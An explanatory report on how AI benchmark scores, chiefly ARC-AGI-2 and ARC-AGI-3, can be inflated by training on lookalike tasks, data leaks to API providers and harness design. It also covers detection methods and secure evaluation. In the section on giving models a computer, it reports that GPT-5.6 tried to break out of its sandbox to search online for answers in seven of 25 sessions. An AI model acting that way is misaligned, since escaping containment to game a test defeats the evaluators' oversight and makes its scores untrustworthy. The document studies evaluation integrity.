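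ARC Prize had reason to refuse even though Anthropic had promised not to train on the data and zero retention is also only a promise. A provider that stores the tasks can put them in the wrong pipeline by mistake, lose them to a hacker, or be ordered by a court to hand them over. Zero retention avoids these risks. An exception for Anthropic would also have made it harder to insist on zero retention with other providers. As a result of the refusal, the leaderboard lacked a verified score for one of the strongest models available.

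Soon afterwards, nobody could test the model. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with an order. By late July, ARC Prize had some ARC-AGI-3 results, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites it for a score of around 20% for "Fable-class" models. ARC Prize's results page has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, so that figure may come from the public games, which ARC Prize can send to anyone.

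Business customers disliked the retention rule too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, who expected Anthropic to change course "because they'll see it in the revenue". Anthropic changed the terms when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

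ARC Prize now lists scores for all three Fable models:

| Model | Listed date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 98.5% | 89.2% | None |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 97.5% | 90.0% | None |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

The date given for Fable 5 is its release date, so ARC Prize must have run the test later. Anthropic published the verified Fable 5.1 scores in the system card on the day of that model's release, so ARC Prize must have tested it beforehand. ARC Prize presumably had zero data retention for these tests, since its own policy requires it.

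Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day retention was still the default when Fable 5.2 came out in November. The zero-retention option is temporary, Anthropic can withdraw it, and it covers customers' "own internal business applications", so a foundation that publishes test scores may need a special arrangement each time.

### FrontierMath and access by contract

A developer can also get hidden test items by paying for the benchmark, without storing anyone's requests. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, although no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

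Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the group should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also kept back the solutions to about 50 problems as a holdout to check for an unfair advantage.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the announced one, and OpenAI may have given the announced model more computing time.

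Later evidence suggests that seeing the problems did not give OpenAI an advantage. Epoch added a harder tier and shared 28 of its problems with OpenAI. In January 2026, Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. The samples are small and the withheld problems may have been easier, but a model that had memorised solutions should have done better on the shared ones.

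By the summer, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of a revised version of the hardest tier, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic isn't known to have had access like OpenAI's, so a model evidently doesn't need such access to score well. Epoch ran this test while Anthropic's retention rule was in force, so unless Epoch had an exception, it accepted the risk that ARC Prize had refused.

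A holdout works well for FrontierMath because the solution to one research problem rarely helps with another. It would work less well for ARC, because a developer that had seen half of the hidden puzzles could generate lookalikes from them and improve on the other half too.

### What the protections leave open

Zero data retention protects well against accidental leaks, because a request that was never stored can't end up in training data. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that, according to OpenAI, the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because the company never had their data.

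Even with zero retention, the tasks are exposed to the provider. The model has to process them, and Anthropic runs real-time safety filters on all traffic, including traffic from zero-retention customers. A provider determined to cheat could copy the tasks as they arrived, and ARC Prize can't inspect the provider's servers. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would keep an evaluator's requests in the evaluator's own cloud account, but Anthropic's software would still read them there. The Batch points out that Anthropic has published neither the technical details nor an independent audit.

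ARC Prize also switches off web search during its tests. A model with web search might describe a puzzle in a query, which would give the search company a copy. Switching search off prevents that leak but doesn't affect what the model's provider can see.

Running fewer tests makes a leak less likely. With the invented 1% risk per entry, halving the 38 entries would lower the chance from 32% to 17%. ARC Prize tests only selected models, but it often tests a model at several reasoning settings and sends the tasks out again for each one.

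Offline evaluation, as in the ARC Prize competition, is much safer because the hidden tasks never reach the entrants. It also no longer limits the test to weak systems, since the 2026 winner's score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks was not far below the best commercial models' scores on the semi-private tasks.

ARC Prize checks open-source systems outside the competition less strictly. It audits their code for hidden logging and unknown APIs, then runs the code on the semi-private tasks instead of the public ones. But it allows these systems to use rented computers and commercial APIs, so the tasks may still leave its control.

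The main obstacle to offline testing is that companies won't share the weights of their commercial models. Open-weight models can be tested offline, but ARC Prize normally tests them through the developer's API or another public provider. Running them on machines it controls would take more work but would keep the tasks away from the developer.

Secure hardware could protect both the weights and the tasks. Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor signs a fingerprint of the program, so the developer and the evaluator can check that it is the one they agreed on. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, the evaluator sends its encrypted tasks, and the program outputs only the score.

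*TRUCE* (2024), by Tanmay Rajore and colleagues, built a system for this kind of private benchmarking and found that secure hardware barely slowed the evaluation. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, ran standard benchmarks on the open model Llama 3.1 in a similar way. Both prototypes worked on a modest scale, but a frontier model runs on many chips at once, and its developer would have to trust the chip maker and let the agreed program run inside its data centre.

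*TRUCE* also tried cryptography that requires no trusted chip. Secure multi-party computation splits each number into two shares, one for each party. If a cell has colour 7, one party might hold 52 and the other −45, and neither can work out the colour from its own share. The parties can add two hidden numbers by adding their own shares, but to multiply them they must exchange messages. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes, so running one this way is far slower. Rajore and colleagues called the overhead tractable for the models they tested, but it could be much larger for a reasoning model, which may write tens of thousands of words about one puzzle.

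### Why detectors find copies but not lookalikes

Some benchmark authors try to make leaks traceable with a canary string, a long random code that they place in every file of the test. Developers can filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that can complete it has probably seen such a document. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, made the method popular, but OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) acknowledged that parts of BIG-bench had still accidentally ended up in the training data.

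A canary string works only while it stays attached to the test. An evaluator has no reason to include it in an API request, and a generator won't add it to new puzzles.

Other detectors look for the test content itself. The simplest ones search the training data for long runs of text that also occur in the test. For grid puzzles, a developer could first put every puzzle into a standard form by trying all eight orientations and renumbering the colours in order of appearance. The search would then find rotated or recoloured copies. It would still miss a new puzzle in which a line bounces off a different obstacle in a different place, because hardly any row of cells would match.

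Outsiders without access to the training data have to examine the model's behaviour. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), by Yonatan Oren and colleagues, compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. A clearly higher probability for the published order suggests that the model was trained on the original file. A model trained only on lookalikes should show no such difference, because its training data didn't include that file.

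Such searches are easy to evade, as work on text benchmarks has shown. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. It matched GPT-4 on several popular benchmarks, and ordinary text matching didn't flag the reworded questions. They proposed having a language model judge whether a training item rephrases a test item. This catches paraphrases, but a puzzle with new grids and a related rule isn't a paraphrase. A judge strict enough to flag such a puzzle would also flag many of ARC's own public training tasks.

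A better check would compare the puzzles' rules instead of their grids, as Nguyen and Trinh did within their own collection. An organiser could compare a developer's practice puzzles with the hidden test this way, perhaps inside an enclave that reveals only the number of matches. The developer would have to supply programs for its puzzles, though, and the organiser would still have to decide how much overlap to allow.

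## Practice or general ability: reading the ARC-AGI scores

Developers rarely publish their practice puzzles, so outsiders must judge a commercial model by its scores, its written reasoning and whatever the developer says about its training data. People first argued over such evidence for ARC-AGI in December 2024, when OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o3

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same tasks earlier that year.

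ARC Prize labelled o3 "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 300 tasks, or 75% of the public training set. The benchmark's rules allow this. Chollet added that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI hadn't generated synthetic ARC tasks. But ARC Prize had not yet tested a version of o3 trained without those 300 tasks, so it couldn't say how much they had helped.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was targeting the benchmark but seemed to deny that it had done any specific work on it. An OpenAI employee said that the tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that OpenAI had done no extra fine-tuning on them for the final version. But a tiny fraction of an enormous amount of training could still mean thousands of attempts at each puzzle, and the employee's statement about fine-tuning was only about the final version. OpenAI may also have held back the other quarter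 of the tasks to check its progress on ARC.

Even so, 300 puzzles with 300 different rules provide much less practice than a million lookalikes. If Chollet was right about the synthetic tasks, o3 had to work out most of the hidden rules itself.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, with neither setting above 3% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested earlier, so the drop from 75.7% could have a cause other than a loss of ARC practice. The low scores on ARC-AGI-2 show that knowing the puzzle format wasn't enough for the harder puzzles, but not whether o3 had relied on practice for the easier ones or couldn't reason well enough for the harder ones.

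### Gemini 3 and the colour code

By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues were more suspicious. They asserted that models were now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 "accidentally or intentionally", and said they could not tell which.

Their evidence came from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning model from Google. ARC Prize's software sends the model each puzzle as rows of digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses to display those digits.

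The digit 3 has no natural connection to green, and a model that assigned ten colours to ten digits at random would get both of these pairings right about once in 90 tries. Gemini had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code during training, and it recognised from the rows of digits alone that the code applied.

The model could have learned the code in several ways, though. People have written about ARC since 2019, so it may have learned which digit stands for which colour from research papers, solver programs and forum posts, without anyone at Google aiming at the benchmark. It could also have learned this from practice puzzles that someone first described in words, like NVARC's.

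Knowing which digit stands for which colour is little help in solving a puzzle, since most rules work the same way in other colours. Recognising an ARC puzzle might help a little more, because the model could then look for the kind of rule these puzzles usually have. A model that never names a colour may have practised just as much, because many developers recolour their practice puzzles at random, which breaks the link between digits and colours.

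Chollet and colleagues believe that this kind of overfitting helps models solve ARC, but they admit they can't quantify the effect. ARC Prize could measure part of it cheaply by giving models the same puzzles with unfamiliar symbols in place of the digits. If a model's score fell, the drop would show how much it relied on the familiar format. A model trained on the rules themselves might keep its score, so a good result would not rule out overfitting.

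### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Familiarity with the old puzzles helped much less on ARC-AGI-3, at least at first, because its games looked nothing like them. Zeng and colleagues reported that the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. By November, several models scored close to 100%.

| Date (2026) | Model | Semi-private score | Harness |
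|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | Standard |
| March to July | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| March to July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| March to July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard, with a new prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
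| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not listed |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | Not listed |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not listed |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not listed |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not listed |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The two harnesses differ in what they carry from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, using features that the model's developer provides. ARC Prize's overview of results gives one score per model without naming the harness, but Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter for its 100%.

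The rise has at least three possible explanations. Developers may have trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the models may have become better at reasoning in general, or the early scores may have been too low because the harness threw away what the models had worked out.

Scores on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 don't predict scores on the games of ARC-AGI-3 very well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. One would expect this gap if Inkling had been trained on practice grids and Sonnet on practice games as well. But Sonnet may just be better at long tasks, and the two models may have used different harnesses.

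### What the harness explains

OpenAI looked into the harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the company expected. It found two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves.

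OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games.

The model's weights were the same in both runs, so practice on lookalikes can't explain the 25-point difference in scores, though it could have contributed to both. The experiment covers only one model on the public games, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. But the result is plausible, because GPT-5.6 learns a game over many moves and would do badly if it kept losing its own conclusions.

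Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, while allowing general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. The Decoder also says it is unsettled whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 through an older interface without features that Anthropic's already had. If it did, part of Opus 5's fourfold lead in July came from the interface.

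Some of the earlier scores aren't quite comparable either. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting models to carry information forward with each move. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says it did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. So the new prompt may account for some of the rise from Opus 4.7's 0.18% to Opus 4.8's 1.5%.

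The largest published effect of memory on the hidden games is for GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize ran in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra mostly did better the more it reasoned, although it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The simplest explanation is that the adapter let Astra remember its earlier thinking, so it could spread that thinking over a whole game instead of redoing it before each move. A sceptic could argue instead that Astra recognised the games, because a model that has to discover unfamiliar rules should benefit from more reasoning.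 The adapter scores can't settle this, because they are so close to 100% that even a large benefit from reasoning would barely raise them.

### Giving the model a computer

Some developers went further and let models write and run their own programs. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an experiment in which the developer Jeremy Berman put Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, with a command for making moves and a log of what had happened. He wrote no instructions or code specific to ARC and cut off internet access. Opus 5 wrote 269 programs and scored 96.2% on the 25 public games.

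*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software company behind Strands Agents, reports a similar result for Opus 5 on the company's own harness. It describes the harness as the minimal one the company's customers use, but parts of the code come from PRO-LONG, a harness that researchers developed for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize has verified neither result, and both are from the public games.

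Opus 5 probably hadn't simply memorised these games, even though anyone can play them. In ARC Prize's own test, with the Standard harness, models had completed only six of the 25 public games by the time Opus 5 came out, and Opus 5 was the first to complete five of those. If it had stored the solutions, it shouldn't have needed a computer to replay them.

A harness can also contain the preparation itself. For ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists developers' self-reported results, the foundation built a "Human Intelligence Harness" with as much human knowledge as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April. In *ARC-AGI Arcade*, the software company Agno gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the notes that GPT-5.6 had made while playing the same games, and Gemini scored 88.78% in one such run. Neither score measures how well the model would learn a game without knowledge from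 earlier players.

But general tools don't guarantee a high score. A May run on the community leaderboard with OpenClaw, an agent harness with memory and code execution, scored only 5.2%. When Berman moved his setup to Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, GPT-5.6 scored 73.7% and needed about three times as many moves as Opus 5. According to 凤凰网, GPT-5.6 also tried to break out of its sandbox to look for answers online in seven of its 25 sessions, while Opus 5 never did. Claude Code and Codex differ, but they are similar enough to suggest that much of the 22-point gap comes from the models.

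The same is true of the hidden games. OpenAI's best score with the Standard harness rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in under two months. A lack of memory held back both models, so Astra itself must have been better, either because it reasons better in general or because it had practised.

### What the recorded games reveal

ARC Prize records each game together with the model's reasoning, so researchers can see how a model reached its score. The foundation reviewed 160 recordings from the public games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand.

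Both models often explained an ARC game's unfamiliar mechanics in terms of games they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and then wasted moves testing the wrong ideas. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout. A model with a lot of practice on ARC-style games should have had better comparisons to draw on, so these recordings suggest that neither model had much of that practice.

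A partial score can include levels that the model won without understanding them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the next one required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

The later models played very differently. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, even though ARC Prize had time to test only one level of reasoning effort. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 also turned games into algebra and came up with equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning.

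Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In one game, its notes recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and listed which to extend or shorten next. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of moves even after AI systems could finish the games.

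These recordings are good evidence that Opus 5 and Astra don't just replay stored moves, because both build a working model of the game and plan with it. The recordings don't show whether they learned to do this from ARC-style games, because a developer who rewarded a model for winning thousands of generated games would probably also produce one that writes down the rules, keeps tidy notes and plans ahead.

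A low number of moves is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a person spends ten moves finding out what the keys do and another ten winning the level. A system that wins in ten moves may have worked out the controls from very little evidence, or it may have practised on so many similar games that it guessed them at once. ARC Prize counts only the moves made in the test, not those made in earlier practice.

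### A private benchmark where Opus 5 gained less

If Opus 5 had become a better reasoner in general, it should also have improved on puzzle games that Anthropic had never seen. Guanghan Ning's Witness is a private collection of such games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Opus 5 did improve on Opus 4.8, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8.

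In one game that used common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said he would expect this pattern from training on genre-specific data, though Witness can't identify what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results didn't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. The conventional game may not have tested novelty, since its mechanics were familiar, and one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Kamradt wanted to see detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks before judging.

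Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He compared this to programming benchmarks, where developers first saturated simple tests such as HumanEval, then moved on to harder competitions, and eventually produced capable coding agents. If interactive puzzles follow the same course, developers will first put most of their training effort into ARC-AGI-3, and broader ability will come later.

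The two men ended up disagreeing less than it first appeared. Both accept that Opus 5 improved on more than ARC-AGI-3, and neither can say how much of its ARC score came from practice. Kamradt is right that one game proves very little, but the overall difference between the two benchmarks doesn't depend on that game. That difference is still the best public evidence that the jump on ARC-AGI-3 overstates the general improvement.

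Part of that difference could come from how ARC-AGI-3 counts moves. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human moves to the system's moves, so a system that needs five times as many moves as the human baseline earns 4%, and one that needs twice as many earns 25%. A benchmark that scores only whether the system finishes would give both the same result. A twentyfold rise in the ARC-AGI-3 score can therefore reflect a much smaller change in how well the model plays, and a comparison with Witness would need the same scoring method.

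The timing is also somewhat suspicious. The Decoder points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was in development after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. Yet GPT-5.6 came out only two weeks earlier, and its score was a quarter of Opus 5's. OpenAI may have had less time or less interest, but an opportunity to practise doesn't by itself produce a high score.

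Evidence from other games is thinner. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text-based adventure game* reports that Opus 5 was the first model to solve a home-made adventure with ten rooms and three keys. Its creator was also adjusting the harness, so the success may not be due entirely to the model. In *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, Migdał and Grabowski had Opus 5 and several other models play Baba Is You, a commercial puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. They found no sign that the models had memorized the solutions, even though the game is seven years old.

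OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. All this suggests that models from mid-2026 could handle games beyond ARC's, but it doesn't show how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from that ability.

### What developers say about ARC-like training data

The most direct way to learn whether a model was trained on lookalike tasks would be for its developer to disclose it. OpenAI's statement about o3 is still one of the more specific disclosures, since it gives the source of the tasks and the share of them that OpenAI used. But it leaves out how OpenAI trained the model on those tasks and how often it repeated each one.

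OpenAI's July post about the two settings explains GPT-5.6's memory in detail but doesn't mention whether the model had trained on ARC-like games. The company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Kamradt calling the new model a "meaningful step change" in both solving new environments and learning to do so efficiently. His judgement carries some weight because he had seen the recordings, but like other outsiders, he couldn't see the training data.

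Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. The Decoder speculates that the company may have paid people to label useful moves and recovery from mistakes in similar puzzles, and this method is plausible. The system card for the later Claude Fable 5.1 describes its training data too broadly to settle the same question about that model.

NVIDIA has been more open than most developers, since it published a set of ARC puzzles for reinforcement learning. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL still scored only 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, according to ARC Prize, but NVIDIA may not have used the puzzles for this model. Developers therefore need to disclose which model they trained on such data and how much training it received, because readers can infer very little about any one score from the existence of a dataset.

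A useful statement about training data would cover puzzles and games that the developer generated as well as any that it copied. A company that trained on a million lookalikes can truthfully say that it never trained on ARC's hidden tasks, or even on its public ones. The statement would also have to cover data from other companies and from older models, since a developer may buy or inherit ARC-style tasks without asking for them.

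### Experiments that would separate the explanations

On the evidence so far, memory accounts for most of the difference between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran the same model both times. If the Standard harness stayed roughly the same over the summer, the rise from GPT-5.6's 7.78% to Astra's 62.7% must come mainly from the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that rise came from practice and how much from better reasoning. The following experiments would help, because practice and better reasoning would produce different results.

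| Experiment | If practice explains the gain | If better reasoning explains it | If the harness explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test old and new models on equally hard games with unfamiliar mechanics, in one harness | New model gains little | New model gains a lot | New model gains little |
| Move an old model to the new harness | It stays far behind | It stays far behind | It nearly catches up |
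| Retrain the new model without ARC-style games | It loses most of the gain | It keeps most of the gain | It keeps most of the gain |

Only a developer can do the retraining, and retraining a large model would be very expensive. Retraining a smaller model from the same family would cost less, though the smaller model might depend more on practice than the large one does.

Moving an old model to a new harness is much easier, and Zeng and colleagues have come close to doing it. With their Schema harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 99% on the public games, after scoring 1.5% on the semi-private ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic developed Opus 4.8 before the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. If so, a model with little or no targeted practice could already do most of the necessary reasoning when the harness organised it well.

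However, whenever Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the better score, so the result does not measure Opus 4.8 alone. They also built the Schema harness for ARC-AGI-3, so some of the preparation may be in the harness instead of the model. ARC Prize could avoid both problems by running Opus 4.8 on the semi-private games with only Anthropic's general memory features. A score of 60%, say, would mean the early results badly underestimated the models, while 5% would mean the newer models' gains were real, whether from practice or something else.

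Testing on unfamiliar games would need a second set that people find equally hard and that uses the same scoring. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) pairs the group's existing benchmark of chess puzzles with a similar one, made of 100 positions from a variant of another well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game's name, the prompts and the models' answers secret so that developers can't prepare for it. If a model improved greatly on the chess puzzles but hardly at all on the mystery game, its progress would probably have come from chess practice.

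For ARC-AGI-3, the comparison would look like this. Suppose a new model scores 50 points more than the old one on ARC's games and 20 points more on the matched games, with the same harness throughout. The improvement that doesn't carry over is

(new − old on ARC) − (new − old on matched games) = 50 − 20 = 30 points

Practice on ARC-style games would most likely explain those 30 points. The other 20 could also come from practice, because practice on one kind of game can improve play on another.

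Outsiders can already do something similar on a small scale with ARC Prize's recordings of the public games. They could count the moves a model makes before the correct rule first appears in its output, and compare games that resemble well-known ones with games that don't. A model that learns quickly should need some exploration in both. If a model gives the rules of the conventional games before making a move, as Opus 5 did on Witness, but does poorly in the unusual ones, it is probably relying on games from its training data.

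## Making the hidden test unlike the public examples

According to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, the public and hidden evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 are independent and identically distributed. Training on lookalikes of the public tasks can therefore help just as much with the hidden ones.

ARC Prize concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that designers who want to test real generalisation must draw their hidden tasks from a different distribution than any tasks they publish. If the public games involve steering through mazes and a hidden game involves balancing weights, practice on mazes shouldn't help much.

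The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 with limited overlap between the mechanics of the public and hidden games. It also reversed the balance between public and hidden material. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,120 public tasks and 240 hidden ones, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize describes the older ratio as roughly 10 to 1, which is right only if you count just one of the two hidden sets. The public games demonstrate the format and aren't meant to teach a system everything it needs.

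Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired, explained the intention in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said an entrant could train on the 25 public games and hope the lessons carry over, but they probably won't because the games are too dissimilar.

### Building games that don't resemble each other

Making 135 dissimilar games took more people than ARC Prize had planned for. It started with a lead designer and an engineer, using the commercial game engine Unity. Unity was too slow to work with, so ARC Prize wrote its own engine in Python, and it hired eleven developers. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk that running the studio was much more work than he had expected. He had to change how he paid the developers halfway through, and he fired those who didn't work out.

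Under the design rules, a game may not contain numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". It should not resemble an existing video game. It needs at least six levels and more than one mechanic, and the later levels have to combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. ARC Prize publicly identifies the games only by four-character codes, since a name could give away the goal.

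Each game also had to pass the studio's check for near-duplicates, which compares the programs that solve the games. Two games count as too similar if a single program can win both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solvers combined. For example, if each solver takes 200 lines of code, the single program would have to be 200 lines or fewer.

Comparing solvers is a good idea because it focuses on what a player has to work out, not on colours and shapes. It also fits Chollet's theory, which measures difficulty by the length of the shortest program. But the 50% threshold is very lenient. If two 200-line solvers share 160 lines, the combined program needs those 160 lines plus 40 for each game, or 240 in total. That is only 40% shorter than the original 400, so the games pass even though four fifths of each solver also works for the other game.

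Games of unequal size pass even more easily. If a 300-line solver contains everything in another game's 100-line solver, the combined program still needs about 300 of the 400 lines, a saving of 25%. If every solver were as short as possible, the check would only catch pairs of games that the same program can beat, because a program that solves both can't be shorter than the shortest solver for either. Real solvers contain some waste, so the check will catch a few more pairs. It therefore filters out near-duplicates but only weakly guarantees novelty.

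It also compares ARC's games only with each other. A hidden game can differ from the other 134 and still look a lot like something in a developer's private collection.

### Why the score counts moves

A player who tries enough buttons will sometimes win a game without understanding it. This happened in the summer of 2025, when ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 with three public and three hidden games. The winning entry, *StochasticGoose*, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those more often. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it cleared 18 levels in 255,964 moves, or about 14,000 per level. ARC Prize admitted that some of the preview games were too easy to beat by random search. Tim Scarfe, who interviewed the entry's developers for his podcast, reports that their method did far worse when scoring took into account how many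 actions it used.

Counting moves measures experience and also penalizes blind search. Only moves sent to the game count, so a model can reason or run code without limit before making one.

For each level that the agent clears, the printed formula is

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of moves the agent took and h is the human baseline. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who cleared the level on their first run through the game and takes the median player, or the slower of the middle two. If the agent doesn't clear the level, it scores zero.

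The levels then get weights equal to their numbers, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The easy opening level, which some agents win by luck, therefore has little influence. A cap limits the score for a game to the weighted share of levels that the agent cleared:

game score = min(weights of cleared levels ÷ all weights, weighted average of level scores)

Take a game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 moves on each. An agent clears the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 moves and gets stuck on the fourth.

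| Level | Weight | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | Not cleared | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |

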